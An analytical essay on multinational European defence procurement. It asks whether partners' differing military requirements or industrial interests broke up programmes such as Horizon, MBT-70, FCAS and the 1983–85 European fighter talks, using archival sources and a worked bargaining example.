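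The prime contractor was to be a joint company owned by GEC-Marconi of Britain, DCN International of France and an Italian consortium. Each country was to assemble its own ships, so the shipyards' basic work was fairly safe, and the firms disagreed over how to manage the project. When the defence minister John Spellar announced the decision in April 1999, the Conservative MP John Wilkinson said that work-share had been "an inherent difficulty" from the start (Hansard, 1999).

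An earlier audit, the National Audit Office's *Major Projects Report 1999* (2000), allows a rough comparison of the causes. By then the ship's expected entry into service had slipped by 57 months. The defence ministry attributed nine of these months to difficulties over who would be prime contractor, and another twelve to disagreements over performance, industrial structure and the missile system contract, without separating the three. Most of the remaining delay came from aligning the ship with the missiles and negotiating contracts. The report also attributes many of the difficulties to differing views of what individual systems had to be able to do. The figures measure delay, which may have had different causes from the break, but they show that both military and industrial disputes held up the project.

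Britain stayed in the programme for the ship's missile system, PAAMS, with France and Italy. Another Conservative MP, John Maples, asked Spellar why the partners could agree on missiles but not on a ship, which would seem easier. Spellar thought the firms had probably worked together much better on the missiles. The missile system was also easier to divide than a hull. The partners could use the same missiles and launchers with either radar, so Britain got the radar it preferred without making the others buy it.

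### Strategy as a source of requirements

Some analysts trace the differences to what each state expects to use its forces for. In the February 2026 survey by Momtaz, Johanna Möhring of Université Grenoble Alpes argued that the underlying problem with FCAS was that French and German strategic interests had failed to align, even after six decades of close ties. She thought governments could reconcile military requirements and industrial interests in practice only if their strategies were compatible. Luis Simón, who also stressed Dassault's wish to control the design, called strategy the deepest of the divisions. He wrote that France has nuclear weapons, values its independence and is comfortable using force, while Germany treats force as a last resort and looks to the United States.

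Pia Fuhrhop, who had put military requirements first, pointed to cooperation that works. European states increasingly form smaller groups around common operational needs, and seven of them are buying armoured vehicles together. One would expect this if differing requirements were the main obstacle. But dividing the gains from a joint purchase is much easier than deciding who leads the design of a fighter, so the example does not rule out an industrial explanation.

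Strategy explains some requirements better than others. It can explain why France wants a fighter that flies from a carrier, but hardly why a navy chooses a particular voltage converter. Strategic and industrial motives are also hard to separate. A government that wants to be able to fight without American permission has a military reason to keep its own aircraft designers employed, so protecting a firm such as Dassault is part of its strategy.

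### Real needs that governments raise selectively

Supporters of the pretext claim can accept nearly all of this. They reply that a government may press a real, long-standing need only when its industry stands to gain. Élie Tenenbaum made this objection to Merz's remark about French needs. Dean (1978) had already found, in *The Future of Collaborative Weapons Acquisition*, that technology, jobs and exports guided European states in joint programmes, and Moravcsik later found the same.

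Horizon fits the reply fairly well. The navies' needs differed in both halves of the programme, and the half that survived, the missiles, was the one where the firms worked well together. The National Audit Office reported a similar case, the anti-tank missile Medium Range TRIGAT. A dispute over industrial arrangements delayed it for two years, until the French firm Aerospatiale became prime contractor and the programme continued. But Horizon's missiles may instead have survived because the radars were easy to exchange, and with so few cases it is hard to choose between the two explanations.

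The MBT-70 is a harder case for the reply. The German army was asking for a tank light enough for its bridges while the requirement was still being negotiated, about four years before Germany announced a separate new tank. Germany already had the Leopard I to sell, and its defence minister had suggested in 1961 that the Americans buy it. But the German army kept raising the same objection within the joint programme. When the tank's weight rose during development, the dispute went up to the ministers, who raised the limit and had the engineers save weight where they could. The prototypes were still too heavy. An old difference can therefore break up a programme late even if no one was saving it as an excuse, because partners often learn what they must give up in a compromise only when engineers try to build it.

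## How to tell a real requirement from a pretext

A government that leaves a programme to protect its industry will say in public that it needs a different weapon, just as it would if the need were real. To tell which is true, a historian has to look at what happened before and after the announcement. The table compares the evidence one would expect if the military need was real and if the strongest version of the pretext claim was right.

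| Evidence | If the need was real | If the need was a pretext |
|---|---|---|
| When the requirement appeared | In national plans, before any quarrel over leadership | During the industrial talks, or it hardened when they went badly |
| Who pressed for it | The armed forces, even against the wishes of national firms | Firms and industrial officials, while the armed forces were indifferent |
| What the government did when partners conceded leadership or work | Kept the requirement | Relaxed it |
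| What it did after leaving | Built or bought a weapon that met the requirement, from any supplier | Ordered from its own industry, whether or not the weapon met the requirement |

The middle version of the claim and the military explanation make the same predictions about timing and about who pressed for the requirement, so only the government's response to a concession can distinguish them.

Timing is the easiest of these to check, but it proves little. If a requirement predates the talks by years, nobody can have invented it for them, but someone may still be using a real need selectively. A late objection can also be honest, as Germany's was with the MBT-70.

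Evidence about who pressed for a requirement is most useful when the armed forces and the national firm want different things. The French navy wanted to buy the American F-18, so it clearly wasn't asking for a carrier aircraft as a favour to Dassault. More often the air staff and the firm ask for the same figure, and the minutes of their meetings can't show which would have given way if they had disagreed.

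A government's actions after leaving a joint programme are harder to fake because they cost money. Britain said it needed a larger ship than Horizon and then built one. France asked for higher performance from the AFVG and then settled for the simpler Mirage F1, which suggests that the higher performance was not essential, although a country on its own may be unable to afford what it needs. Buying the weapon abroad would be the strongest evidence that the requirement was real, because a government that left to protect its own firms would be unlikely to do so.

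The Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), a joint fighter project launched by Britain, Italy and Japan in December 2022, shows how a requirement can pass some of these tests and still serve an industrial purpose. Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research institute, told the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee that very senior Japanese air force officers had told him 2035 was "an absolute cut-off" for having the aircraft ready (*The Global Combat Air Programme*, 2024). The armed forces are pressing for the date, and it matches the expected retirement of Japan's F-2 fighters.

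But the date also protects the firms already in the programme. Bronk said that admitting Saudi Arabia as a full partner would mean undoing much of the agreed work-share, which would make the 2035 date impossible to meet and cause Japan to leave. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *The Global Combat Air Programme* (2025) advised against any new partnership that could endanger the date. We could tell how much the deadline itself matters only by seeing how the three countries treated a newcomer that wanted a large share of the work but could join without causing delay.

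### An invented negotiation

An example with made-up numbers shows why concessions are informative. Countries A and B are designing a fighter together. A wants a heavy aircraft, and B says it will leave unless the aircraft is light. B can do reasonably well on its own, so it will leave if staying means a loss of more than 5.

If B is sincere, it loses 10 when the partners adopt A's specification (the full set of requirements) and 2 when A gets the design lead. If B is insincere, the figures are reversed. A can make two offers:

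| A's offer | Sincere B | Insincere B |
|---|---|---|
| "Your specification, our lead" | Loses 2 and stays | Loses 10 and leaves |
| "Our specification, your lead" | Loses 10 and leaves | Loses 2 and stays |

A can use either offer to learn which kind of partner B is. A can't learn this from an offer that changes both things at once, because whatever B's motives, B loses 12 if A takes both and nothing if A concedes both. Real negotiators usually trade in such packages. The European fighter talks of 1983 to 1985 are valuable evidence partly because the partners bargained over both the aircraft's weight and the role of prime contractor.

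B might also care about both things equally and lose 4 if denied either one. It would then accept either offer and leave only if denied both, for a total loss of 8. The middle version of the pretext claim describes this kind of partner, which would give up a light fighter that its air force really wanted.

Bluffing makes the answers less reliable. Suppose a sincere B is offered its own specification under A's lead, which would mean a loss of 2. It might refuse in the hope of getting the lead as well. If B thinks A will give in with probability p, and that otherwise the talks will collapse with a loss to B of 5, its expected loss from refusing is 5(1 − p). That is less than 2 when p is above 0.6. If B is that confident, it will refuse an offer it would otherwise accept, and A will wrongly conclude that B cared only about the lead.

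An insincere B has a different reason to bluff. If it accepts A's heavy aircraft as soon as it gets the lead, everyone can see that weight was a pretext. Its payoff from leaving is 3 lower than from accepting, but it may still leave to avoid embarrassment at home or distrust in later negotiations.

Side deals can mislead outsiders too. A might offer a sincere B work worth 6 on a helicopter if B accepts the heavy fighter. B's net loss from the fighter is then 10 − 6 = 4, and B stays. A historian who did not know about the helicopter deal would see a country abandon its military requirement and might conclude that the requirement was a pretext. OCCAR balances work across many programmes, which gives governments room for such trades.

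The example also treats B as a single actor. Suppose instead that its air staff has the sincere partner's losses and its main aircraft firm has the insincere partner's, and that the minister gives the air staff's losses a weight of w and the firm's a weight of 1 − w. Adopting A's specification then costs the government

10w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 8w

and losing the lead costs it 10 − 8w. If w lies between 0.375 and 0.625, both costs exceed 5. The government rejects both offers, although its air staff would have accepted one and its firm the other. If a new minister then changes the weights, the country will seem to have changed its mind about what it needs.

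Experts disagree about how much weight even well-known countries give to industrial, political and military aims in weapons programmes. Bronk told the Lords that Germany generally looks at such programmes from an industrial angle first, then a political one and "maybe, eventually" a military one, while France does almost the reverse. But General Stehlin thought France put industry first.

### What the specification leaves open

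The example so far assumes that A can accept B's specification and still keep the lead. A third view holds that the military explanation and the pretext claim are both too simple. The specification and the lead often can't be separated, on this view, because whoever leads the design also decides much of what the specification means in practice.

The economics behind this view comes from the theory of incomplete contracts. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, start from the fact that a contract covering every case can be extremely costly to write. The critical question, as Hart (2017) put it in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, is then "who has the right to decide about the missing things?" Grossman and Hart divide contractual rights into specific rights, which the contract lists, and residual rights of control, which cover everything else and belong to the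 owner of the asset. If a publisher orders a set number of copies of a book and later wants a second print run that the contract does not mention, the owner of the printing press decides whether to print it.

Hart's main example is a case of what economists call hold-up. A power plant next to a coal mine signs a long contract with the mine for the quantity, quality and price of the coal. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters, and the contract does not rule it out. The mine can keep supplying high-ash coal or demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal. The plant has little choice, since bringing coal from another mine may be very expensive.

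An air force with a couple of hundred new fighters is in a similar position to the power plant. Its specification may list the aircraft's range, weight and the missiles it must carry. If an enemy introduces a new radar fifteen years later, the pilots may need different software or a missile that did not exist when the partners signed. Whoever holds the design authority then has a large say in how soon the pilots get the upgrade and how much it costs.

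Fighters stay in service long enough for this to happen many times. Leonardo's *Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) marks major milestone* (2025) announced Edgewing, a joint company that will be the design authority for the GCAP aircraft throughout its life, which is expected to last beyond 2070. The UK Government's *Over £4 billion invested in next-generation fighter jet with new international contract* reports that the three governments have since awarded Edgewing £4.6 billion for the next stage of the design. If the aircraft enters service in 2035 as planned, its users will be asking for changes for at least 35 years.

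Suppose that in the invented negotiation the leader takes every decision the specification leaves open in its own favour, and let q be the share of the specification's military value that depends on those decisions. If a sincere B gets its own specification under A's lead, it now loses 2 + 10q and leaves if q is above 0.3. If it gets A's specification and the lead, it loses 10(1 − q) and stays if q is at least 0.5. So once q reaches 0.5, a sincere B responds to both offers as an insincere one would. The assumption is extreme, since partners can give each other vetoes over later changes, but even a milder one would make the offers less informative.

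### Modifying a weapon in wartime

Governments describe control over later changes to a weapon as a military need. The British minister for defence procurement told MPs that sovereignty "is what this is about for us", meaning that Britain could still service and support its aircraft in a time of "heightened military strife". In a 2022 letter to Richard Berthon, the official responsible for Britain's future combat aircraft, the UK Government (2022) listed "freedom of modification" among the features of the planned system. Control over the design was thus part of the requirement, so it would make little sense to ask whether a dispute over it was really about control or about the requirement.

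The same freedom is very valuable to industry. Bronk told the Lords that support, maintenance, upgrades and fitting new equipment are a core part of any fighter manufacturer's business, and that firms want to keep as much of the upgrade work as they can. He also described jobs as the reason "why we are doing this", whereas the minister gave a rather different account of GCAP.

A legal right to modify an aircraft is also of little use without people who know how. Hart similarly argues that buying the coal mine would not help the power plant much if nobody could replace the mine's manager, who could then demand a huge pay rise for supplying cleaner coal. A government that wants to be able to modify its fighters therefore has a military reason to keep its own designers in work.

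Japan's choice of partners shows how hard it is to separate the motives. In 2018 the American firm Lockheed Martin proposed a hybrid of its two most advanced fighters, the F-22 and the F-35. Japan rejected it because the Americans would disclose too little of the technology, according to *The New Partnership among Italy, Japan and the UK* (Marrone, 2025). The insincere partner in the invented negotiation likewise turns down a powerful aircraft because someone else would control it. But Japan had depended on the United States when it developed the F-2, and wanted more autonomy this time. It also wanted to revive its aviation industry, and its refusal fits both aims.

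Italy had a similar experience when it bought the F-35. Marrone reports that limited technology transfer and "black boxes", parts whose inner workings the buyer cannot see, frustrated Italian officials and firms. In Aviation Week, Berthon called freedom of action and freedom of modification central to GCAP and said that all three partners had struggled to get them with the F-35.

### Where the third view runs out

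Grossman and Hart's theory does not by itself explain why a partner would walk out. In their model, both sides have the same information and can renegotiate at no cost, so they always reach an efficient deal in the end. The owner of a residual right can even give it up for a payment. Control affects how the partners divide the gains and, because they foresee that division, how much each invests beforehand.

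That part of the theory fits a complaint from Dassault about FCAS. The University of Montpellier's *Delays Surrounding the Aircraft of the Future* quotes the firm's chief executive asking how it would be protected from competitors if it shared its know-how and the programme ended two years later. A firm with that worry will share less. To explain why a partner leaves, though, the model needs another element, such as uncertainty about what the other side would accept or a loss that money cannot compensate for.

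Engineers can also design an aircraft so that a country keeps some control over it without leading the design. Tony Osborne of Aviation Week told the Lords that the Swedish Gripen fighter keeps its flight software separate from the software that runs its sensors and weapons, so the Swedes can add a missile without recertifying the flight software. On a joint aircraft built this way, each country could in principle change its own weapons and sensors while another led the design. Osborne was cautious about Britain's version of the idea and said it was still unclear how open such systems really are.

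Other functions are much harder to share. Bronk thought Germany probably doubted that France would give it meaningful design authority over the command and control of an aircraft that carries French nuclear weapons.

Evidence against the third view would be a partner with a full share of the leadership leaving a project over a figure stated outright in the specification. West Germany came close to this with the MBT-70. It had equal authority over the design, and a weight limit in tons leaves the design authority very little to interpret.

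It also could not explain why a government would drop a requirement in exchange for work that brings jobs but no say in the design, such as a final assembly line. That trade would be good evidence that the requirement was a pretext. All four Eurofighter countries insisted on having their own assembly lines, so governments value this kind of work for its own sake.

The third view would have most trouble explaining a partner that left to keep control and then imported a weapon it could not modify. The GCAP countries are a milder case. They insist on the freedom to modify their next fighter, yet all three bought the F-35, with planned fleets that Marrone puts at 115 for Italy and 147 for Japan. Perhaps that freedom matters less in wartime than ministers say, as Moravcsik would have expected. Or perhaps a country will accept one fighter it cannot modify if it can modify another.

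## The European fighter talks of 1983 to 1985

Between 1983 and 1985, Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Spain tried to agree on a single fighter to enter service in the mid-1990s. They argued about its weight, engines and wing, and about who would lead the design. France left in August 1985 and built the Rafale alone. The other four developed the European Fighter Aircraft, now called the Eurofighter Typhoon. *Eurofighter Typhoon* (Ritchie, 2025), a study for the Royal Air Force's historical branch, draws on British government papers. It presents French motives mostly as British officials understood them while they were bargaining with France.

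### Rival designs before the talks began

An earlier joint fighter project, which British Aerospace and the West German firm Messerschmitt-Bölkow-Blohm had proposed and Dassault had then joined, collapsed in 1981. The three firms broadly agreed on the aircraft's shape, with two engines, a triangular wing and small foreplanes near the nose. Money, differing requirements, and disagreements with France over project leadership and the choice of engine all caused trouble. Each side then developed its own demonstrator. Dassault's ACX led to the Rafale, and the British EAP first flew in August 1986.

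British Aerospace badly needed a new fighter. Without its proposed P.110, the firm would "forfeit its design capability" in conventional combat aircraft, according to a Treasury memo of April 1982 that Hayward quotes in an article for The Aviation Historian. But when Michael Heseltine became defence secretary in January 1983, RAF planners learned that they were unlikely to get a new fighter except through collaboration. Heseltine reckoned that a national aircraft would cost Britain 15 to 20 per cent more. He also hoped that the partners, who wanted 800 to 1,000 aircraft between them, could export nearly as many again.

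The five air staffs met in Paris in April 1983 and agreed on much, including a general preference for two engines. In the autumn, differences emerged over the aircraft's role and its engines. Four of the air forces wanted it mainly for air combat, while the French put more weight on attacking ground targets and said the aircraft might have to fly from carriers. The four also wanted at least 7 tonnes of thrust (about 69 kilonewtons) from each engine and considered adapting an existing one. The French wanted a new engine with no more than 7 tonnes of thrust. Using an existing engine would have left the French engine maker Snecma with a marginal role at best.

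French officers came to several of these meetings without authority to negotiate. At a tense meeting in London in November, their delegation made four long telephone calls to Paris, stayed up into the early hours and returned the next day ready to compromise. The resulting document recorded the disagreements over role and thrust without settling them.

### Two agreements that no aircraft could satisfy

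In Madrid in July 1984, the five defence ministers agreed to study an aircraft with a "basic mass empty" of 9.5 tonnes, which is roughly its weight without fuel, weapons or pilot. Heseltine described this to the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, as a compromise between the about 10.5 tonnes his military advisers thought necessary and the 8.5 tonnes the French had first wanted.

Other accounts agree on the French figure but not on the British one. DeVore and Weiss give 11 tonnes, and Hayward refers to a British "12 tonnes" concept. The higher figures may come from an earlier stage or include equipment that Heseltine left out. Heseltine's figure is probably the best guide to the British position in 1984, because he had negotiated the compromise himself and gave the figure in a private minute to Thatcher the following February. Sources also differ on West Germany. Hayward writes that it favoured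 the 8.5-tonne aircraft. Ritchie puts its preference closest to 9.5 tonnes, which DeVore and Weiss say it proposed.

The ministers used weight as a rough measure of cost. A British official brief later called it an unsatisfactory measure, chosen for lack of anything better. The French regarded the 9.5-tonne limit as final, but the other four countries expected the aircraft to gain another quarter of a tonne during development.

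In Rome in October, the five air chiefs signed a staff target that set figures for manoeuvrability, range and equipment. The RAF had wanted an agility figure near the top of those under discussion but accepted the lowest to secure French agreement. Within weeks the firms reported that no aircraft of 9.5 tonnes could meet the target. British procurement officials thought an aircraft held to that weight would probably be no better than the American F-18, which was already in service.

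France now insisted on the weight and the other four on the target, and each side could point to an agreement that all five countries had made. Senior procurement officials from the five met in Bonn in November and listed the main differences:

| | France | The other four |
|---|---|---|
| Thrust per engine | 80–82 kN | 90 kN |
| Wing area | 47.5 m² | 50 m² |
| Standard engine bay | No | Yes |
| Allowance for weight growth | 250 kg | 250–600 kg |

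The engine bay mattered commercially. The British wanted one that could hold a new engine, the American GE404 or the RB199, which British, German and Italian firms made for the Tornado. With such a bay, the aircraft would not need a Snecma engine.

### What a quarter of a tonne meant

By early 1985 the four firms were proposing an aircraft of 9.75 tonnes, and Dassault one of 9.5 tonnes. In a draft paper for Thatcher that circulated in April, Heseltine found it "hard to believe" that a quarter-tonne difference should be "make-or-break". Air Marshal Sir Donald Hall, a deputy chief of the defence staff, objected that the difference would probably be 0.75 tonnes once the aircraft was in service, enough to decide whether it was militarily viable.

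Heseltine and Hall were counting different things. Dassault's 9.5 tonnes already included 250 kilograms for growth. The other firms' figure did not, and British Aerospace expected the 9.75-tonne aircraft to enter service at 10.325 tonnes. The gap in service would then be

10.325 − 9.5 = 0.825 tonnes

which is close to Hall's figure. With the extra equipment that the RAF wanted, the British aircraft would weigh 10.65 tonnes, and the gap would be more than a tonne.

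The dispute over weight was also a dispute over engines. If each aircraft carried 4 tonnes of fuel and weapons, Dassault's, with two 82-kilonewton engines, would have a thrust-to-weight ratio of 1.24. The four firms' aircraft would have a ratio of 1.31 with the 92-kilonewton engines they proposed in March, and 1.17 with the French engines. Under these assumptions, a partner that accepted the extra weight also had to accept the larger engine, and Snecma was designing a smaller one.

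The extra weight of the 9.75-tonne design also allowed a fuselage 10 centimetres longer, which left room for equipment that the RAF considered essential and that did not fit in the 9.5-tonne aircraft. The officer in charge of the RAF's requirements thought that some loss of performance might be acceptable if the equipment fitted.

Even so, the British limit was less firm than Hall suggested. In February Air Chief Marshal Sir Peter Harding, the vice chief of the defence staff, had told Heseltine that the RAF could probably "live with" an aircraft of 9.5 to 9.75 tonnes. The requirements officer advised that the partners needed to agree only on the 9.75-tonne version, because each country could add its own equipment later. He wrote that the 10.65-tonne figure "need not be agreed internationally". In January 1986, after France had left, the four firms admitted that an aircraft meeting the full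 requirement would weigh 10.517 tonnes, and he was not surprised. The French had some reason to insist on a rigid limit if their partners were already planning to exceed it.

The French navy's needs made a heavier aircraft even harder to accept. French officials had agreed to leave those needs out of the feasibility studies, but the French study raised them again in February 1985, and by April officials were demanding a carrier-capable aircraft. They said that the catapult, arresting gear, deck and lifts of the carrier *Foch* required an in-service weight below 9.75 tonnes, a wing of 49 square metres and engines of 82 kilonewtons. The 10.325-tonne aircraft would have been well over the limit. The other countries replied that the French navy had not signed the staff target and that governments had told the firms to ignore naval requirements.

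The limit on thrust is harder to explain than the limits on weight and size. It may simply have been the thrust an aircraft of that weight needed. By late July France was offering engines of 86 or 87 kilonewtons, so at least that part of the naval requirement was negotiable.

### Industrial interests on both sides

In March 1985 the British ambassador in Paris reported a French campaign to make the ACX the basis of the joint fighter. He thought France could wait, because every delay gave Dassault more time to sell its Mirage 2000 and develop the ACX into a credible programme. Hayward also lists protecting Mirage exports and strengthening Snecma among France's aims. Heseltine believed that the French defence minister, Charles Hernu, sincerely wanted a joint aircraft. But he told Thatcher that French industry, its trade unions and perhaps other ministries would accept one only under clear French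 leadership.

*New Wings for Europe* (Venditti, 2019), a history of the fighter project and the Ariane rocket, describes France as an independent and often unreliable leader in European aerospace projects generally. This conduct doesn't establish a motive, since a country might behave this way to protect its firms or because it needed different weapons.

Dassault's conduct in the industrial studies gave its partners more specific grounds for suspicion. Ministers had told the firms to produce a joint design, but Dassault refused to discuss technical matters with the other four companies. In February 1985 officials therefore received two designs, one from Dassault and one from the other four. The French government declined to order Dassault to cooperate. In April Dassault told the West German defence minister, Manfred Wörner, that French regulations prevented it from sharing technical information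 until the governments had committed themselves to a project led by Dassault. Neither Wörner nor Heseltine believed this.

Dassault exchanged some information after ministers met in May. In July, however, it said that it needed six to nine months to check the other companies' data before project definition, the next phase, in which the firms would work out the design in detail. It said it could start at once if the project used its own design. Dassault may have had honest doubts about the data, since any firm knows its own figures better than a rival's, but the checking would have delayed only an aircraft that Dassault did not lead.

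British firms also had much at stake. British Aerospace wanted partners of equal status, which ruled out Dassault as leader. It also wanted each country's work-share to depend on how many aircraft its government bought. Counting exports that a partner might bring in would have favoured France. Its chief executive, Sir Raymond Lygo, worried about the firm's future as Tornado production declined. He suggested going ahead without France or building a British fighter if the five countries could not agree on equal terms. British Aerospace also wanted a share of the front fuselage and flight testing. British ministers meant to secure the high-pressure turbine, one of the most demanding parts of the engine, for Rolls-Royce.

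Some of the British technical figures also had commercial origins. Rolls-Royce argued for a 93-kilonewton engine that could grow to 100, so that it could compete with the GE404. Its XG40 demonstrator engine produced 90 kilonewtons, the minimum the four countries were seeking in November 1984. Heseltine told Thatcher that the fighter needed the larger engine to counter the Soviet threat, and that Britain also wanted to put it in the air defence version of the Tornado.

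The defence ministry's sales organisation opposed concessions on size, partly because a smaller aircraft would be harder to export. It calculated that fighters were by far the most valuable part of the world arms market and hoped to win back some of the business that Britain had lost to Dassault. Both the sales organisation and the trade and industry department would have preferred an all-British fighter to further compromise, although Britain probably could not have afforded one.

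In *European Fighter Aircraft*, a letter to the trade and industry secretary, Norman Tebbit, Heseltine wrote that industrial factors would "play a large part in determining the way forward", particularly British Aerospace's position relative to the French. In March 1985 the MP Stan Thorne asked the government for news to give 16,000 worried aerospace workers around Preston, according to Hansard (1985). The heads of the British army and navy complained that the fighter had bypassed the usual procurement procedures, partly under pressure from what they called "the industrial lobby".

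### The last three months

On 7 May a cabinet committee set the conditions on which Britain would enter project definition. The aircraft had to meet the RAF's requirements and have engines with at least 92 kilonewtons of thrust, and Britain, France and West Germany were each to get about a quarter of the development work. The committee wanted negotiators to make every effort to stop France from leading on the airframe, though it did not insist that Britain lead the design.

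At a meeting in Rome on 16 May, Wörner refused to go above 9.5 tonnes, which left only Heseltine holding out for 9.75. Over the following weeks, Wörner's air staff and technical experts persuaded him that the lower limit would severely restrict the aircraft, and he reluctantly changed his mind. This is good evidence that military arguments mattered, because Wörner and his chancellor, Helmut Kohl, both had reasons to stay with the lighter aircraft. Wörner had wanted to keep the cost down, and Kohl wanted to keep France in the project.

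In London on 17 and 18 June, France proposed a design office in Paris and a French technical director, in return for which Britain could head one of the industrial consortia. Heseltine told Thatcher that this amounted to French domination and was unacceptable. The ministers came closer to agreement on development work, with 24.5 per cent each for Britain, France and West Germany, 16.5 for Italy and 10 for Spain. France asked for a larger share because of the aircraft its navy would buy, but was willing to consider deferring the increase until production. The ministers gave the firms until 15 July to find a common solution and implied that any countries able to agree would then go ahead.

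Officials from the five air forces met at Warton, in Lancashire, in early July to compare designs in a flight simulator. Britain, West Germany and Italy concluded that the fighter needed engines of 91.7 kilonewtons. Spain thought 87 was enough. The French did not use the simulator and asked for another six months to a year of studies.

After the deadline the two sides came much closer on the main figures. On 23 July Germany proposed an aircraft of 9.75 tonnes with 90-kilonewton engines and a wing of 50 square metres. France offered up to 87 kilonewtons and 49 square metres. Heseltine and Wörner privately agreed that they could go down to 89 kilonewtons and 49.5 square metres if necessary. That left a gap of about 2 per cent in thrust and 1 per cent in wing area, down from about 10 and 5 per cent in November. Yet at the July meeting the French delegate also questioned work-shares that Hernu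 had earlier seemed to accept.

Wörner and Heseltine had meant their lower figures for a meeting of ministers that never took place. Nothing in Ritchie's account suggests that anyone put them to France, so the French may never have known how close they were to agreement. On 25 July the British government was still telling Parliament that it wanted a five-nation agreement (Hansard, 1985). The next day Heseltine told Thatcher that if the talks failed he would support going ahead without France. Thatcher's files also include a letter from his office, *European Fighter Aircraft*, with comments on a draft telegram to British ambassadors that set out the case for going ahead without France.

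Procurement officials held the final meeting in Turin on 1 August. It ran into the early hours of 2 August, when Britain, West Germany and Italy signed an agreement for the aircraft that Germany had proposed in July. Spain joined in September.

By then, France and Britain each had an alternative to a deal with the other. France was the only country that could realistically build a fighter alone. Once Kohl's government was willing to proceed without France, Britain did not need to make further concessions. British officials had believed for months that Kohl would take that step only after every attempt to include the French had failed, which helps to explain why they kept negotiating with a partner they no longer trusted.

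French leaders were divided. On the day of the Turin meeting, the French prime minister told Thatcher that France's "technicians" opposed the joint fighter while President Mitterrand strongly favoured it. DeVore and Weiss, drawing partly on an interview with François Heisbourg, report that Émile Blanc of the French procurement agency asked Hernu on 2 August for permission to withdraw. Hernu trusted Blanc's professional judgement and agreed. In October Mitterrand proposed that the countries' aircraft industries take part in both fighter projects. In *MT message to Francois Mitterrand*, Thatcher said she was disappointed that a five-nation project had not proved possible. British and German ministers asked for details of the French proposals, received little and were unwilling to delay their aircraft again.

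### Did the partners offer Dassault the lead?

DeVore and Weiss, citing a 1992 book by Schwartzbrod, write that France's partners gave in to the French procurement agency's demand to make Dassault prime contractor, though West Germany was reluctant. If this is right, France won the leadership and still left because of the aircraft's specification, which would be strong evidence for the military explanation.

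The British papers contradict this, at least for Britain. In May the cabinet committee wanted to block French leadership of the airframe, and in June Heseltine rejected a French technical director. On 26 July he said his "absolute bottom line" was that the partners share the senior posts and that the fighter be a new design rather than a derivative of any one country's aircraft.

On 8 June the heads of the British, German, Italian and Spanish aircraft firms wrote to their defence ministers that they had made no real progress with Dassault on technical leadership, overall management or work-shares, and that Dassault still wanted effective leadership of the whole project. Heseltine might have hidden an informal offer of leadership from colleagues who already feared that he would concede too much, but Dassault would hardly have needed to pursue leadership if it had already been given it.

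The other account may be based on some looser understanding. In February British Aerospace worried about a tacit deal that would give Dassault the lead on the airframe and Rolls-Royce the lead on the engine. Heseltine doubted that France would want this exchange, because it was trying to build up Snecma as a rival to Rolls-Royce. The German government may also have made promises to France that British officials never saw. According to the British record, however, Britain never accepted Dassault as leader, and France was not choosing between a project it led and an aircraft it needed.

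### Testing the French requirement

The timing supports the French case fairly well. By November 1983, before the firms began their joint studies, France was already asking for a smaller engine, more emphasis on ground attack and possibly a carrier version. But the earlier project had broken down partly over leadership, and Dassault was already working on the ACX, so the requirement did not entirely predate the industrial quarrel. The history of the carrier requirement is more suspicious. France mentioned it in 1983, agreed to leave it out of the studies and brought it back when the industrial talks were going badly. France had carriers, so the need was real, but French officials seem to have raised it selectively.

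It is easier to tell who pressed for the British requirement than for the French one. RAF officers fought for a heavier aircraft against their own minister, who was willing to give up some military capability to keep France in the programme. They would probably have done so even if British industry had gained nothing from it. The French air chief signed the staff target in October 1984, but the following spring his staff proposed changing the target if a 9.5-tonne aircraft could not meet it. The French air force may have been following Dassault, or it may have learned from the firms' studies that it could not afford everything it had signed for. Wörner, who had no French firm to protect, supported the same weight limit until May.

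The most useful evidence would be how each side responded to concessions, but neither side made an offer that separated the aircraft's weight from the project's leadership. France proposed a light aircraft under French leadership, which would have denied Britain what it wanted on both issues. Germany's final proposal combined a heavier aircraft with shared leadership, which denied France what it wanted on both. The French refusal therefore does not show whether weight or leadership mattered more.

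Both governments were more willing to compromise on the aircraft than on French leadership, which supports the middle version of the pretext claim. France started at 8.5 tonnes and accepted 9.5, and it raised its thrust offer from about 81 kilonewtons to 87. Britain came down from about 10.5 tonnes to 9.75, gave up some agility and was prepared to accept less thrust than its cabinet committee had demanded. But France still wanted to run the project from Paris, and Britain still refused, though it did not ask for the design lead itself.

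The small gap in July does not account for weight growth. By France's own figures, an aircraft that started at 9.75 tonnes and grew by half a tonne would have been too heavy for the *Foch*, however close the two sides were on wing area. If the carrier requirement was firm, the two sides were still designing different aircraft.

### The Rafale and the Typhoon

After leaving the talks, France built an aircraft much like the one it had asked for. *The Gray Threat*, a RAND study by Lorell, Raymer and colleagues (1995), compared the two fighters while both were flying as prototypes. The table converts the study's figures to metric units.

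| | Eurofighter | Rafale |
|---|---|---|
| Empty weight | 9.75 t | 9.06 t |
| Thrust per engine | 90 kN | 73 kN |
| Wing area | 50 m² | 46 m² |
| Internal fuel | 4.0 t | 4.3 t |
| Maximum external load | 6.5 t | 8.0 t |
| Main role | Air combat, with some ground attack | Air combat and ground attack, with a carrier version |

The Eurofighter figures for weight, thrust and wing area are the ones agreed in Turin, so they were probably still targets. By 1988 the British defence ministry already expected its version to weigh 10.57 tonnes. The difference in weight between the aircraft in service therefore also depends on how much the Rafale grew. The unadjusted figures differ by 0.69 tonnes, close to the 0.75 tonnes that Hall had predicted.

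The Rafale's engines were smaller than even those France had proposed for the joint aircraft at the start of the dispute over weight. This suggests that France really wanted a smaller fighter and had been offering to compromise. The smaller engines also suited Snecma, which built them.

The carrier version is better evidence that the French need was real. Lorell and colleagues report that the manufacturer claimed it was only about 590 kilograms heavier than the land version, which would make its empty weight about 9.65 tonnes. That is just under the limit French officials had given for the *Foch*, and the aircraft was tested on that ship. All Rafales, including those that never go to sea, carry about 160 kilograms of extra structure for catapult launches and arrested landings. A common design would probably have added similar weight to the other four air forces' aircraft.

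The two aircraft nevertheless ended up closer in role than the arguments of 1983 might suggest. Both had two engines, a triangular wing and foreplanes, and both could fight other aircraft and attack ground targets. The Eurofighter had more thrust for its weight, which suited the RAF's emphasis on air combat, while the Rafale could carry a heavier load of weapons and fuel tanks. These differences mattered militarily, but they were matters of emphasis. Apart from the carrier version, the partners could probably have settled them if they had agreed on who was to lead.

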